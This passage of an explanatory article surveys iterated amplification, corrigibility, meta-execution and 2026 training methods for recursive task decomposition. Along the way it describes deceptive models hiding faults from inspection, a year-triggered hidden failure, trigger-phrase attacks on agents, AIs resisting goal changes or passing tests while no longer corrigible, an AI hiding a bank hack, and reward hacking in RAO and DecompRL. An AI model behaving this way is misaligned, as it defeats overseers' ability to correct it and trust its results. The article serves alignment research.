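This assumes that the checker recognises a faulty split on seeing it, which is a separate problem when the task is beyond human scale. If the checker recognises only half of the faulty splits it sees, the chance of finding one falls to about 78 per cent. If it never recognises a certain kind of fault, more checks won't help find it.

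Rare faults also take many checks to find. With one faulty split in 1,000, the same confidence takes about 3,000 checks, and with one in a million it takes about 3 million. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, adds that failures too rare to appear in random samples can become much more common when conditions change. His extreme example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, so no sample of its behaviour in 2025 would contain the failure. Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, thinks estimating such probabilities from a model's internal workings is more promising. His team has tested methods for this on language models with one to four layers, which are tiny by current standards.

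Faults can also come from how decisions fit together. Ought describes a tree of workers who each act sensibly on the small part of the problem they can see, while the computation as a whole fails without anyone noticing. In the transit example, workers in one branch might assume that fares will rise while workers in another assume they will stay the same, and every individual split could still pass inspection. Ought suggests a command that turns the whole tree into data for the workers to examine. But they would have to examine this data in small pieces too, and Ought worries that doing so may require the same ability the system lacked.

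Hubinger discusses having Amp(M) inspect M whenever its training target changes, and notes that the inspections must be frequent enough to catch deception when it first appears. A model that is already deceptive might hide the evidence from later inspections.

### Would a cooperative system correct its own drift?

Labels, ratings and checks all depend on people looking in the right place. Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) offers a reason to hope that the system would help them do so. He uses *corrigible* broadly, to describe an AI that helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control.

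Agents generally prefer to build successors that share their own preferences. If an agent has a slightly distorted version of its overseer's preferences, it will tend to pass on the distortion, and the next agent may add another. A corrigible agent instead wants its successors to share the *overseer's* preferences. It may know these only roughly, but it knows the overseer would want it to understand them better. Christiano therefore describes corrigibility as a "basin of attraction". Systems that start close enough move towards what people want, so the first one doesn't have to be perfect.

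He applies this to amplification. As a system combines more and more copies, its values may gradually change, but the system will keep trying to correct the change unless it is large enough to disrupt corrigibility. For example, a decomposer that had started leaving noise out of its transit questions might notice that it had no recent guidance about noise, and ask a planner whether it still matters.

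In that example, the correction comes from the planner's reply. Corrigibility gives a system a reason to seek human input and act on it, but the input still has to come from outside the system. A model that took over all of H's work and had no way to consult anyone could be entirely willing to accept correction but have no human input to act on.

Christiano called his argument informal and accepted that a system that has to learn corrigibility may fail to apply it in unfamiliar situations, so corrigibility cannot be the safeguard against that kind of failure. In a comment on Stuart Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), he agreed that nobody had defined the concept precisely and that there was no training method he believed would ensure it.

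### Doubts about the basin

A half-trained system may not be in the basin at all. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, argues that partially learned goals will often give an AI a reason to avoid further changes to its goals, because it can usually achieve a goal better by continuing to pursue it. Hudson therefore looks for ways to construct goals that would lead an AI to accept updates. Christiano considered a similar objection in 2017. He agreed that a system is fragile if it cooperates only because it shares its overseer's long-term values, since a small difference in values could make them adversaries. He hoped for systems that act on what the overseer wants in the short term, which includes being able to switch them off. The disagreement is partly about which of these motives training would produce.

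Another doubt is whether a system stays corrigible when the work of splitting tasks is itself split up. Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) compares the problem to translation. A good translator relies on knowledge that they can't put into words and can use only when they read a whole sentence. If the sentence is divided among people who each see one word, much of that knowledge is lost. Dai argues that being helpful to someone, and working out what they mean, may depend on the same kind of knowledge. A system built from small steps might then be too literal to notice that a request was ambiguous. Christiano awarded the objection $5,000 in *Prize for probable problems*, his 2018 contest for criticisms of his approach.

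In his replies to Dai, Christiano distinguished incompetence from incorrigibility. If a user asks an AI to make money and it hacks a bank, not realising that the user would object, he considers it incompetent. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hacking because the user would have stopped it. He thought that systems could probably avoid the first mistake, and that it wouldn't be serious enough to push them out of the basin.

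The same discussion shows how closely corrigibility can depend on the wording of subquestions. Christiano advised against asking "What is the fastest way to make the user some toast?" and suggested asking instead for the fastest way that also leaves the user in control, or asking about each method's drawbacks at the same time. A person writing subquestions can follow this advice, but a trained decomposer might learn to drop the extra words if they rarely changed the answer during training. Their absence would matter only in the unusual cases they were meant to cover.

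*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* is mainly about drift that nobody can see yet. It compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake, but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Repeated testing will soon let them fix the leaks, but it won't show whether the hull can withstand larger waves. They have to work that out from an understanding of waves and materials. The essay argues that machine learning has no comparable theory, and that developers can train away a visible fault without knowing whether they have removed its cause. A cooperative AI would be of limited help, because it too would be guessing about conditions it had never experienced.

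Iterated amplification runs into this difficulty by design, since each round prepares X for larger questions than it could handle before. X might split every question about a bus route as H would, but start splitting questions differently when planning transport for a whole country. The essay concludes that relying on the basin is almost certain to fail. It bases this estimate on imagined flaws that could pass every available test, and says this method may overstate the risk. It also says that better tools for examining models would improve the odds somewhat.

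According to the essay, developers may not be able to catch problems by going more slowly and checking the AI as each new situation arises. By the time the most important changes happen, the AI may be capable enough to recognise a test and pass it even if it no longer wants to be corrected.

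## What does meta-execution propose?

Meta-execution is a way to build a capable agent from many copies of a weaker one. Each copy sees a small part of the problem and decides only what should happen next, such as which question to ask or which piece of data to look at. Paul Christiano proposed it in 2016 as a form of amplification. He hoped the group would keep the original agent's values while being more capable and harder to manipulate.

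Meta-execution treats every choice the system makes as a question that copies of the agent can split into subquestions. This includes the choice of a useful subquestion, which is itself a question, as we saw with supervised splitting.

### Messages, pointers and four operations

Meta-execution represents all data as messages. A message is a short text that may contain pointers to other messages or to agents. A pointer shows a label and hides what it refers to. An agent that receives the message "Which is smaller, [green] or [purple]?" can look at what the two pointers refer to or pass them to another agent without looking.

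Ought traces this device to annotated functional programming, in which the data are nested messages in ordinary language. Without pointers, a question would have to include all the data it concerns, so nobody could ask an agent about a list of a million items. Pointers let a programmer store a whole book as a chain of messages, each holding one sentence and a pointer to the rest. Recursive language models also pass long texts by reference.

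An agent can do four things:

- *Look*: open a pointer and read the message behind it.
- *Spawn*: create a new agent and receive a pointer to it.
- *Ask*: send a message to an agent and see its reply.
- *Reply*: finish by sending a message to whoever asked.

Messages and agents never change once they are created. An agent that asks for a sorted version of [purple] receives a pointer to a new list, and [purple] stays as it was. Similarly, when agent A answers a question, the asker receives a pointer to a new agent, A′, which remembers the exchange, while the original A does not. In Ought's example, someone asks for the size of an American football field and then asks, "What about a soccer field?" The second question has to go to A′, because only A′ remembers the first.

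Under this rule, each agent only has to return whatever is most helpful to the agent that asked. If agents could alter shared data, they would also need to know who else relied on it and why. The rule suits software better than people, because a person can't be reset to before they heard a question. For human workers, Ought suggests giving each message to a different person, along with a written record of the conversation so far.

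### Finding the smallest number in a list

Suppose an agent receives the question "What is the smallest number in [a]?", where [a] is the list 7, 3, 9. The system stores the list like this:

- [a]: the list with first number [b] and remaining numbers [c]
- [b]: 7
- [c]: the list with first number [d] and remaining numbers [e]
- [d]: 3
- [e]: the list with first number [f] and remaining numbers [g]
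- [f]: 9
- [g]: the empty list

The agent might proceed as follows:

1. It looks at [a] and sees the pointers [b] and [c].
2. It looks at [c] and sees that this list is not empty.
3. It asks a new agent, "What is the smallest number in [c]?" The new agent goes through the same steps with the shorter list and replies "[d]".
4. It asks another new agent, "Which is smaller, [b] or [d]?" That agent opens both pointers, finds 7 and 3, and replies "[d]".
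5. It replies, "The smallest number is [d]."

The agent that received the question sees only how the list is put together, not the numbers in it, and it would take the same steps with any list of two or more numbers. Ought shows how much work this can save with a similar task, counting the items in a list. A worker demonstrates once that the answer for an empty list is 0, and once that the way to count any other list is to count the items after the first and add 1. Since the worker never looked at the items, the system can store these actions and reuse them for every list. The stored actions amount to a counting program that nobody wrote explicitly.

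As in Ought's budgeted scheme, an agent that asks a question passes on part of its budget. Each look and each message uses one operation, and an agent can return what it doesn't use. Suppose the first agent starts with 20 operations. It uses two to look and one to ask, and gives 12 to the agent that handles [c]. That agent needs eight and returns four. The first agent then uses one operation to ask for the comparison and gives three to the agent that makes it. That agent needs two and returns one, so the first agent has six left at the end.

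If the agent handling [c] had received only five operations, it would have run out before it could compare 3 with 9. It would then have had to reply immediately, but it could have used that reply to report an error and ask for more operations. With this method, a list of a million numbers takes about six million operations. Christiano gives a billion operations as an example of a starting budget.

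### Splitting the choice of how to split

In the list example, the first agent chose its own subquestions. Meta-execution adds what Christiano calls a level of indirection. The top-level question is now what an agent in a certain state should do after receiving a certain input, and it refers to both the state and the input through pointers. The question about the list is part of the input.

Ought describes this as replacing H, the overseer, with a whole tree of copies of H. Whenever the system would have asked H for the next action, it creates a new task, "What action should we take in context [x]?", and gives it to the tree. For the list, the work might go like this:

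1. An agent asks what kind of request [x] contains. The reply is "a request for the smallest number in a list".
2. It asks for ways to find such a number. The reply describes two methods. Method [m] finds the smallest of the remaining numbers and compares it with the first. Method [n] compares the first two numbers, drops the larger one and starts again.
3. It asks which method suits [x]. The reply is "[m]".
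4. It asks what [m] requires next, given what has already happened in [x]. The reply is "look at the list".

The system looks at the list only now. Choosing between [m] and [n] meant choosing how to decompose the task, and the system made that choice through another decomposition.

The regress has to end with a decision the agent makes without help, as in step 1, when it decided to ask about the kind of request. Another layer of indirection could split that decision too, but the number of steps grows quickly. Finding the smallest of three numbers took 19 actions, counting the replies. If the system needs 20 steps to choose each action, the total is 380 steps, and a second layer would raise it to 7,600. Distillation is meant to keep the amount of computation manageable.

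Liam Donovan, a reader who found the indirection confusing, guessed that a version without it would start the tree with the specific question someone wants answered. He asked whether the messages and copies mainly make the group more capable, while the indirection mainly makes it more secure. Christiano expected the same mechanism to do both. The indirection clearly helps with security, though, because it lets the group decide how to handle a request that no single agent has read in full.

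### Getting an answer out

The tree returns a message, which can take any form. It might be "the number of days in a week" when the surrounding software needs the character 7. Christiano's solution is to keep asking simpler questions until the answers need no interpretation.

The software first asks what text the agent should output. To read that text, it asks for the first character and then for the rest of the text. To read a character, it asks for its numerical code. To read a number, it asks whether the number is zero and whether it is odd, then repeats both questions with half the number, rounded down. The character 3 has the code 51, and the answers to whether the number is odd are yes, yes, no, no, yes, yes. Read backwards, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, they give 110011, which is 51 in binary. If a reply is neither "yes" nor "no", the software asks again.

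The software also asks what state the agent should end up in. This answer needs no conversion, because a state is itself a message.

### What stays fixed and what the agent can learn

A programmer writes the four operations, the budget rule and the questions used to read the answer, and these don't change during training. The way messages work is also fixed. A pointer always stands for the same content, and a good reply is accurate and helps the asker.

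Meta-execution does not fix the agent's *policy*, its way of choosing the next operation. The agent could choose [m], [n] or a third method. The policy might come from a person, from a model that imitates a person, or from training on rewards. In the 2018 experiments, the fixed rule contained knowledge about each puzzle, such as the fact that 13 applications of a permutation can be split into six, six and one. The fixed part of meta-execution contains no such knowledge and determines only what an agent can do at each step.

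Christiano's earlier idea of *approval-directed algorithm learning* makes the same division. A learned controller carries out a computation one operation at a time, and a person scores each operation. The controller learns to choose operations that the person would rate highly. This applies Christiano's more general idea of an approval-directed agent to the steps inside a computation. Such an agent estimates how its overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating.

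Scoring steps gives different results from rewarding outcomes. If a controller sorts a list correctly through a trick that nobody understands, outcome training reinforces the trick, but a person scoring the steps may reject it. The person may also reject a good step because its purpose isn't clear. Meta-execution makes that mistake less likely, because every operation serves a question written in words, and the scorer can judge whether the operation helps answer it.

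### Why keep the inputs small?

In *Universality and security amplification* (2018), Christiano distinguishes two ways a cooperative agent can go wrong. The first is bad luck. If each copy of the agent has an irresistible urge to cause harm on one random day in a million, the chance that a majority of three independent copies has the urge on any given day is about three in a trillion. The second is an *attack*, an input that reliably makes the agent stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotage. Adding copies doesn't help against an attack, because the same input would affect every copy.

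Meta-execution might make agents harder to attack by giving each one only a small input. Suppose an agent fails whenever it reads a certain phrase. If one agent reads the whole request, anyone who knows the phrase can trigger the failure by including it in the request. In meta-execution, different agents can read the separate words while others handle pointers to their meanings, so perhaps no agent ever reads the whole phrase. Agents can also vary their wording at random, which makes it harder for an attacker to steer them into writing the phrase themselves.

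Christiano generalizes this argument. He assumes that every question has some level of complexity, and that the group splits complex questions into simpler ones until it reaches basic questions it can't split further. If the simplest attack on an individual is more complex than all the basic questions, the group can split any input that complex into harmless pieces. An attack on the group then has to be more complex than an attack on an individual. Building groups out of groups would increase the required complexity further, until no attacker could find an attack that worked.

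The argument requires subquestions to be simpler than the questions they come from. Christiano defines the complexity of a question Q as k(Q) = −log μ(Q), where μ(Q) is the probability that a random process draws Q. Half the time, this process draws some other question and then picks one of the subquestions that arise in answering it. If each question leads to N subquestions, then μ(Q′) for a subquestion Q′ is at least the total probability of all the questions that lead to it, divided by 2N.

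With 16 subquestions per question, Q′ is certain to be simpler than its parent if more than 32 equally likely questions could have led to it. "What does a kilometre of tunnel cost?" passes this test easily, because it could come up in planning almost any underground line. A subquestion that repeats most of the details of one city's plan might fail, because a reader could guess which question it came from. Splitting must therefore discard information about the original question. Christiano wrote that this definition of complexity could not be right and that he expected someone to find a better one.

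### High and low bandwidth

William Saunders named two versions of the overseer in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018). A *high-bandwidth overseer* is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day for a task and can look at as much of the input as time allows. A *low-bandwidth overseer* can read only inputs, including replies to subquestions, that belong to a limited set, and passes everything else along unread. Saunders concluded that Christiano's hopes rested mainly on the low-bandwidth overseer, although many readers of Christiano's work had the high-bandwidth one in mind.

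The set of questions has to be small enough for people to check. Christiano felt fairly safe about a set of 10⁸ questions, unsafe about 10³⁰, and unsure where between them attacks would start to appear. He based the lower figure on a rough calculation. A person who writes a test question every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people produce about two million. By aiming for likely weaknesses, they might find attacks ten to 1,000 times as often as random testing would, which would make their year's work equivalent to between 20 million and two billion random tests. He would have been surprised if such a search found an attack on a careful overseer briefed on the known risks.

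Saunders worked out roughly how much an overseer could read at each limit:

| Kind of input | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

The limit is higher for typical English because the words are easier to predict. Even so, a low-bandwidth overseer could not read most newspaper sentences.

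Saunders also pointed out that such an overseer doesn't need to be a person. If the set of inputs is finite, people can record an answer to every one, and a lookup table of those answers can replace them. At 30 seconds per answer, 10⁸ inputs would take one person about 400 working years, or 1,000 people about five months. A reason to doubt that a lookup table could do a task by consulting itself many times is therefore also a reason to doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could do it.

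### Safe steps, unsafe group

Checking every input to an individual agent doesn't guarantee that the group will behave well. Christiano gives the example of two subquestions, "What does the user want?", which is answered with a description of the user's values, and "Which behaviour is best according to those values?" Both seem harmless, but together they make the system pursue an estimate of the user's values as if it were correct. If the user later objects, the estimate may imply that the system should ignore the objection.

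In his exchange with Wei Dai, Christiano recommended asking, "Given my best guess about the user's values, what should I do?" This wording allows the answer to be "check with the user". But an overseer has to know that the wording matters, and a well-intentioned one may not. Christiano expected that the theory of corrigibility would have to advance before people could reliably avoid such mistakes.

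Eric Langlois raised the broader concern that limiting what each agent sees leaves the whole system open to hostile inputs, and Christiano awarded him $3,000 for it in *Prize for probable problems*. Meta-execution can carry out any computation that a computer can. The agents could simulate a simple computer by storing its memory behind one pointer and its current position behind another. Each agent would see only a trivial step, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, while the whole program did something they would all have refused to do. Christiano later added a note to his own work on security, saying it had become clear that meta-execution could not solve the problem alone. He still considered the basic approach plausible.

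### What gets lost when nobody sees the whole task?

Dai's translation example was an objection to the low-bandwidth overseer. He expected such an overseer to lose unspoken knowledge, including how to do a task well, understand a request, and be helpful.

Christiano had already accepted that the system would lose some abilities. He proposed to keep splitting tasks, leaving an "impoverished overseer", as he called it, that could respond only to the billion most common questions. After enough rounds, an agent that started out fluent in French might know no French and could only suggest consulting a dictionary. He thought this might be acceptable if the system learned to use outside sources well, including human translators. It could then build up knowledge of French in its stored state instead of relying on what the overseer knows.

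Dai thought the same dilemma remained. If the system learns from outside experts in large pieces, it may expose them to the attacks that small inputs were meant to prevent, and then learn from people it has corrupted. Learning in small pieces again misses the knowledge that experts can't put into words. He also asked why one shouldn't train an ordinary machine-learning system directly on the outside sources if the individual agents do little more than follow literal instructions. Christiano had already conceded that using outside information means weighing its benefits against its risks. He claimed only to have separated that problem from the problem of training the agent.

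Christiano also tried to show how small steps could interpret a sentence, a task that seems to require considering all of it at once. Dai gave him an ambiguous 20-word sentence about undisciplined children who could not sit still, and asked how meta-execution would interpret it. Christiano's system would divide the sentence in two at every possible point. For each division, it would ask for the most plausible meanings of both halves, then for the meaning of every combination. A 20-word sentence has 19 division points, so with three candidate meanings for each half, the top level alone would have 171 combinations, and the system would have to repeat the process on each half.

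Christiano said that running the full tree would be exponentially slow. A fluent reader might notice the second reading of the sentence immediately, but he doubted that the system could find it without searching a very large database of examples or looking for similar meanings that a writer might have confused with the first.

Saunders reports that Christiano was more confident about images. Christiano had played three rounds of a game in which two people try to convince a judge about the contents of a picture that the judge can't see. One player might claim that the picture shows a cat because the ears are pointed, and that the ears are pointed because two lines meet at a 60-degree angle at the edge of one. If the players disagree about a single pixel, the judge may look at it. Christiano believed that the honest player could win quite easily, and that amplification could follow the same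 chain of claims upwards from the pixels. Three rounds are little evidence, though, and the game works better for some features than others. A judge can't tell from a single pale pixel whether a cat has whiskers, because the pixel might equally be white fur.

Dai then questioned whether this indirect approach made tasks harder than they needed to be. Machine-learning systems could already learn to translate from pairs of sentences, but translating through meta-execution seemed to require knowledge of linguistics that those systems had not learned. He made the same point about chemistry. A network might learn to predict a property of a molecule from examples, while an overseer who split the task would probably ask for a simulation of the molecule's quantum mechanics, which is much harder to learn.

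Christiano agreed that this limits amplification in general, since the subtasks can't be much harder to learn than the task itself. He thought the system should find and use whatever pattern the ordinary network had found, and would not have to simulate the molecule. But some of these patterns will work without any internal structure that anyone can identify, and he accepted that using them would need a separate argument for safety. He warned that the usual risks of machine learning would return if the system found the patterns by trying many trees and keeping whichever performed best.

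### Splits that no person would choose

A planner comparing two transit designs would ask about passengers, costs and disruption. In a low-bandwidth system, the first question might be what kind of request has arrived, followed by which words in it name a place, and then whether two pointers refer to the same street. A person, or a model copying a person, answers each question, but nobody would plan a transit system this way. The decomposition is unlike human work even before training changes it, because the limit on inputs rules out the splits that people would naturally make.

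This complicates the idea of drift. With a high-bandwidth overseer, developers can compare the system's subquestions with the ones H would have asked about the same task. A low-bandwidth overseer never sees the task, so that comparison would show a large difference from the start. Developers could still check whether the system's small decisions match the ones people made about the same small inputs, but even if they all match, the tree as a whole might not reflect what a person would have wanted.

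Low-bandwidth oversight also changes what the AI learns from people. Saunders wrote that "AI learns to reason from humans" no longer describes it well, because people first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI learns from the result. One reason for optimism about high-bandwidth oversight was that human overseers would use common sense and reach solutions that other people could follow. That reason doesn't apply to the low-bandwidth version, although Christiano hoped that small steps would still produce a model of the world that people could understand. This made Saunders more nervous about the approach. He still saw uses for high-bandwidth oversight, including as a temporary measure for limited tasks if nothing better was ready in time.

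A lookup table that people filled in once and never updated would be a fixed decomposition in the strictest sense, even though it came entirely from human answers. The main open question in *Universality and security amplification* is whether such a table could support unlimited intelligence. Langlois's example shows that a table can simulate a computer, but somebody would still have to supply the program. Christiano wanted a "core" of simple questions from which a large enough group could work out for itself how to approach any problem, except those that require knowledge it can't obtain.

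He was unsure where this core would come from. Assuming that amplification works well, he gave about a 50 per cent chance that it would use an explicit core that people understand, and the same chance that it would use a messy core learned from humans. With a learned core, nobody would be able to write down the rules by which the system splits its tasks.

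## How are models trained to decompose tasks for themselves?

Christiano was unsure where a system would get its knowledge of how to split tasks. Several methods published in 2026 use outcome-trained decomposition, in which the model tries different ways to split a task and reinforcement learning makes the ones that earned the highest rewards more common.

Training a model to decompose tasks requires some output to reward. An answer key often exists for the final answer to a task, but not for the subtasks that a model invents. For example, one question in DeepDive, a set of web-research problems, asks for the release year of a film. To answer it, an agent has to discover that the film retells a legend linked to the last ruler of a Southeast Asian state. The answer key contains only the year, 1962, so if the agent asks one copy of itself to identify the state, another to identify the ruler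 and a third to find the legend, trainers can't use the key to check any of their replies.

A wrong year wouldn't show which copy made the mistake, and a correct year could be a lucky guess. *Credit assignment* means working out which parts of a long effort deserve credit for the result. When the model invents the subtasks, this requires judging both whether each copy solved its subtask and whether the subtask was worth setting.

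One way to make this easier is to give the model a fixed list of skills instead of having it invent subtasks. In *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026) write such a list for each kind of task. After every attempt, the model grades itself from 1 to 5 on each skill, and the system divides the task's reward among the skills in proportion to how far each grade is above 1. For example, if an attempt at a science experiment earns 0.4, and the model gives itself 5 for gathering the equipment and 2 for interpreting the results, the first skill receives 0.32 and the second 0.08. The model can't increase its total reward by grading itself generously, because the grades only affect how the reward is divided.

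The full method, which also lets the model retry failed attempts, beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 11.5 points on simulated science experiments and 9.8 points on a navigation game. The difference was within noise on two question-answering and research benchmarks. But a list written in advance can't cover the subtasks that a recursive agent creates as it works.

### Scoring every agent in the tree

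In Recursive Agent Optimization, or RAO, Gandhi and colleagues train the parent and child copies of a recursive agent together. Each copy gets its own reward:

reward = own success + λ × (share of its children that succeeded)

Success is a score from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the bonus for delegating well. With λ = 0.4, a parent that solves its task and has three of its four children succeed earns 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3. A parent that fails while all its children succeed earns 0.4.

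The judge depends on the task. In TextCraft-Synth, a crafting game modelled on Minecraft, a program can check whether a child made the item its parent asked for. Oolong-Real consists of questions about very long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, and no program can check work such as a summary of one part of a transcript. The language model GPT-5-mini judges the children's work on Oolong-Real and DeepDive.

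| Benchmark | Judge of the subtasks | Single agent | Recursive agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth, all tasks | Program | 73% | 96% |
| TextCraft-Synth, hard tasks | Program | 20% | 88% |
| Oolong-Real, average score | GPT-5-mini | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| DeepDive | GPT-5-mini | 24% | 40% |

The single agents were also trained with reinforcement learning, but could not delegate. The crafting results are the most impressive, because both systems trained only on tasks of medium difficulty. The DeepDive result is based on 50 questions, so the difference is 20 correct answers against 12. On the DeepDive questions that both systems solved, the recursive agents were 18 times slower, because each step depended on the one before. On hard crafting tasks, where child agents could work at the same time, the recursive agents were 2.5 times faster.

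Gandhi and colleagues found that success on medium crafting tasks after 100 training steps was 89 per cent when each child had its own score, but 79 per cent when every child received the root agent's reward. A tree has one root but may have dozens of agents further down, so RAO gives each level the same total weight to stop the children from dominating training. Without this correction, success fell to 75 per cent.

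The main runs used the delegation bonus only on Oolong-Real. On the other two benchmarks, λ was zero, so a good split increased a parent's reward only by making the parent's own task easier to solve.

In a separate crafting experiment, Gandhi and colleagues based the delegation bonus on the number of successful children instead of the share. With λ = 0.4, ten trivial subtasks would then earn a parent 4 points, four times the reward for solving the actual task. The model launched more and more easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success rate dropped sharply after 40 training steps. Basing the bonus on the share removed the incentive to multiply subtasks, but a parent can still collect the full bonus by setting one very easy subtask.

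### Writing the rubric before the child starts

A pass-or-fail score can't distinguish an excellent solution from a barely adequate one, and it requires a call to a program or judge for every agent in the tree. In SERA, a method by Lyu and colleagues, the parent writes a rubric for each subtask, which is a short list of criteria with weights that add up to 1. After the child finishes, another call to the same model scores the child's work against the rubric.

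One of their two benchmarks, TextWorld-Sync, is a cooking game in which several agents share a kitchen. A parent that asks a child to slice a carrot might write this rubric:

- the child has the carrot (0.3)
- the carrot is sliced (0.5)
- the knife is available to other agents again (0.2)

A child agent that slices the carrot but keeps the knife scores 0.8, and one that runs out of steps before finishing scores zero, regardless of its progress. Only the root agent's reward comes from the game.

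The parent has to commit to the rubric before the child starts, so it can't choose criteria to fit what the child did. It could still choose criteria that almost any child would meet. For example, the criterion "The child looked for a carrot" would produce high scores but teach the child very little about slicing.

### Why rubrics need an outside check

An untrained model writes rubrics that don't reliably track success, so Lyu and colleagues train it to write better ones. The same network also solves the subtasks, and they argue that if it were trained to write rubrics using the task reward, the two abilities could adapt to each other. The network could learn to write rubrics that favour whatever it already does and to produce solutions that satisfy them, so that scores rise while the work gets no better.

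They therefore train the rubric writer on verified outcomes. The system copies the state of the game at the moment of delegation and runs the same subtask eight times. A program checks the results on TextCraft-Synth, and a language model judges them on TextWorld-Sync. The rubric should score every successful attempt above every failed one by at least a margin δ. For each such pair, the penalty is:

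max(0, δ − score of the success + score of the failure)

With a margin of 0.2, there is no penalty if the rubric gives a success 0.8 and a failure 0.3. If it gives them 0.6 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.1. If it wrongly gives the success 0.4 and the failure 0.7, the penalty is 0.5. A rubric that gives every attempt full marks has a penalty of 0.2 on every pair, so leniency towards all attempts is no longer an advantage. The system skips groups in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, because they contain no pairs to compare.

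Lyu and colleagues also tried adding a reward for rubrics that spread their scores widely, which requires no outside labels. Average success on TextCraft-Synth fell from 74.8 to 65.8 per cent. A rubric can spread its scores widely and still rank failed attempts above successful ones, so the spread is a poor substitute for knowing which attempts worked.

The ranking penalty doesn't determine the overall level of the scores. A rubric that gives successes 0.9 and failures 0.6 satisfies it, so failed children can still earn a substantial reward. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that self-evaluation could drift from real success, particularly when outside checks are fewer or less reliable.

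### Rewarding the split itself

Rubric scores show how well a child did its subtask, but not whether the parent should have set it. For that, SERA has a separate reward for each delegation:

R × (leaves under the delegation ÷ all leaves in the tree)

Each delegation receives a reward equal to R, the result of the whole task, multiplied by the fraction of the task's leaves that fall under that delegation. A leaf is an agent that did its work without delegating. If a task with eight leaves is solved with R = 1, a delegation with three leaves under it receives 1 × 3/8 = 0.375, and a delegation to a single leaf receives 0.125. If the whole task fails, R is zero and no delegation receives any reward, even if some of the child agents did well. Training applies this reward only to the words in which the parent describes the subtask.

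The formula measures how much of the tree lies under a delegation, which is a rough guide to whether the delegation was useful. If the agents behind those three leaves each split their work in two, the same delegation would cover six leaves of 11 and earn 0.55, even if the extra agents added nothing useful. A root agent that passed its whole task unchanged to one child would earn the full reward if the child succeeded, because the child would be the only leaf. Limits on depth and on steps per agent restrict such unnecessary delegation, and Lyu and colleagues suggest weighting leaves by importance in future.

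Overall, SERA beat RAO by an average of 5.38 points on TextCraft-Synth and 13.14 points on TextWorld-Sync. Adding its parts one at a time shows where the improvement came from:

| Subtask score | Rubric training | Delegation reward | TextCraft-Synth | TextWorld-Sync |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail (RAO) | No | No | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| Rubric | No | No | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| Rubric | Yes | No | 74.8% | 60.3% |
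| Rubric (full SERA) | Yes | Yes | 74.3% | 65.1% |

Learning to write rubrics contributed most of the gain in the cooking game. Lyu and colleagues think that learning to judge subtasks also makes the model better at solving them, because the same network does both.

The delegation reward did not help with crafting, where subtasks are mostly independent. In the cooking game, it raised success on the hardest tasks from 5 to 23 per cent but lowered it on medium tasks from 93 to 85 per cent. Adding the reward to RAO without rubrics did not improve the average on either benchmark. Direct training on how to split tasks therefore helped only in some conditions, and most of SERA's advantage came from better judgement of the work.

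RAO scored 69 per cent on crafting, far below the 96 per cent that Gandhi and colleagues reported. Lyu and colleagues allowed only three levels of delegation and 20 steps per agent, and included a fourth level of difficulty on which RAO scored 3 per cent. SERA's lead over RAO was measured under those limits. Both benchmarks are artificial, and the experiments used only one small model, with four billion parameters.

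### Testing a function inside many programs

In programming, a part that has no answer key can also be judged by trying it in many different whole programs. *DecompRL* (Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a model to split a programming problem into functions. For each function, this copy writes a name, the expected inputs and a description of what it should do. A second copy then writes several versions of each function without seeing how it wrote the others.

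Since the versions are independent, a computer can combine them freely. With six functions and eight versions of each, 49 calls to the model (one for the split and 48 for the functions) produce 8⁶ = 262,144 possible programs. During training, the system picks 512 of them at random and tests them. A program scores 1 if it passes all the tests for the original problem and 0 otherwise.

No test exists for the individual functions, but their effect shows up in the results. Suppose a problem has two functions, A and B, with two versions of each:

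| | B₁ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | passes | passes |
| A₂ | fails | fails |

Half of the four programs pass. None of the programs without A₁ pass, so A₁ gets a credit of 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. All of the programs without A₂ pass, so A₂ gets 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Leaving out either version of B doesn't change the pass rate, so both get zero. DecompRL makes this comparison with a kind of average that gives extra weight to successes, because the goal is to find at least one working program. It credits splits similarly, by comparing the results of eight different splits of the same problem.

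DecompRL outperforms ordinary reinforcement learning only when the model can use a lot of computation. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, a model trained with DecompRL solved 18 per cent of problems when it could generate 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text) for each, while one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning solved 29 per cent. With 100,000 tokens, DecompRL led by 44 per cent to 40, and with 500,000 by 48 to 44. Splitting easy problems helps little, since a good model can write the whole program in one attempt.

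Testing hundreds of programs also takes time. DecompRL produced 512 candidate programs by generating about 4,000 tokens instead of 198,000, but running the programs took so long that total computing time fell by only 15 per cent. Running the tests on many processors at once gave speed-ups of up to 3.6 times.

The model split tasks into fewer functions as training went on. If it puts everything in one function, there is nothing left to combine and the method becomes ordinary program writing. Decugis and colleagues regard this trend as a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. They delayed it by giving still more weight to successes and by training the two copies in turn. Rewarding the model for using more functions led to another form of reward hacking, much like RAO's bonus for every successful child.

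### A decomposer that writes hints

The methods described so far reward a decomposition when the resulting subtasks are completed. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) instead reward it for helping another model solve the original problem. Their method, A²D, first trains a decomposer to write subquestions for mathematics problems. A second model, the reasoner, receives the original problem and the subquestions and makes several attempts. The decomposer earns a reward of 1 if at least one attempt gives the correct answer and the subquestions are in the right format, and 0 otherwise.

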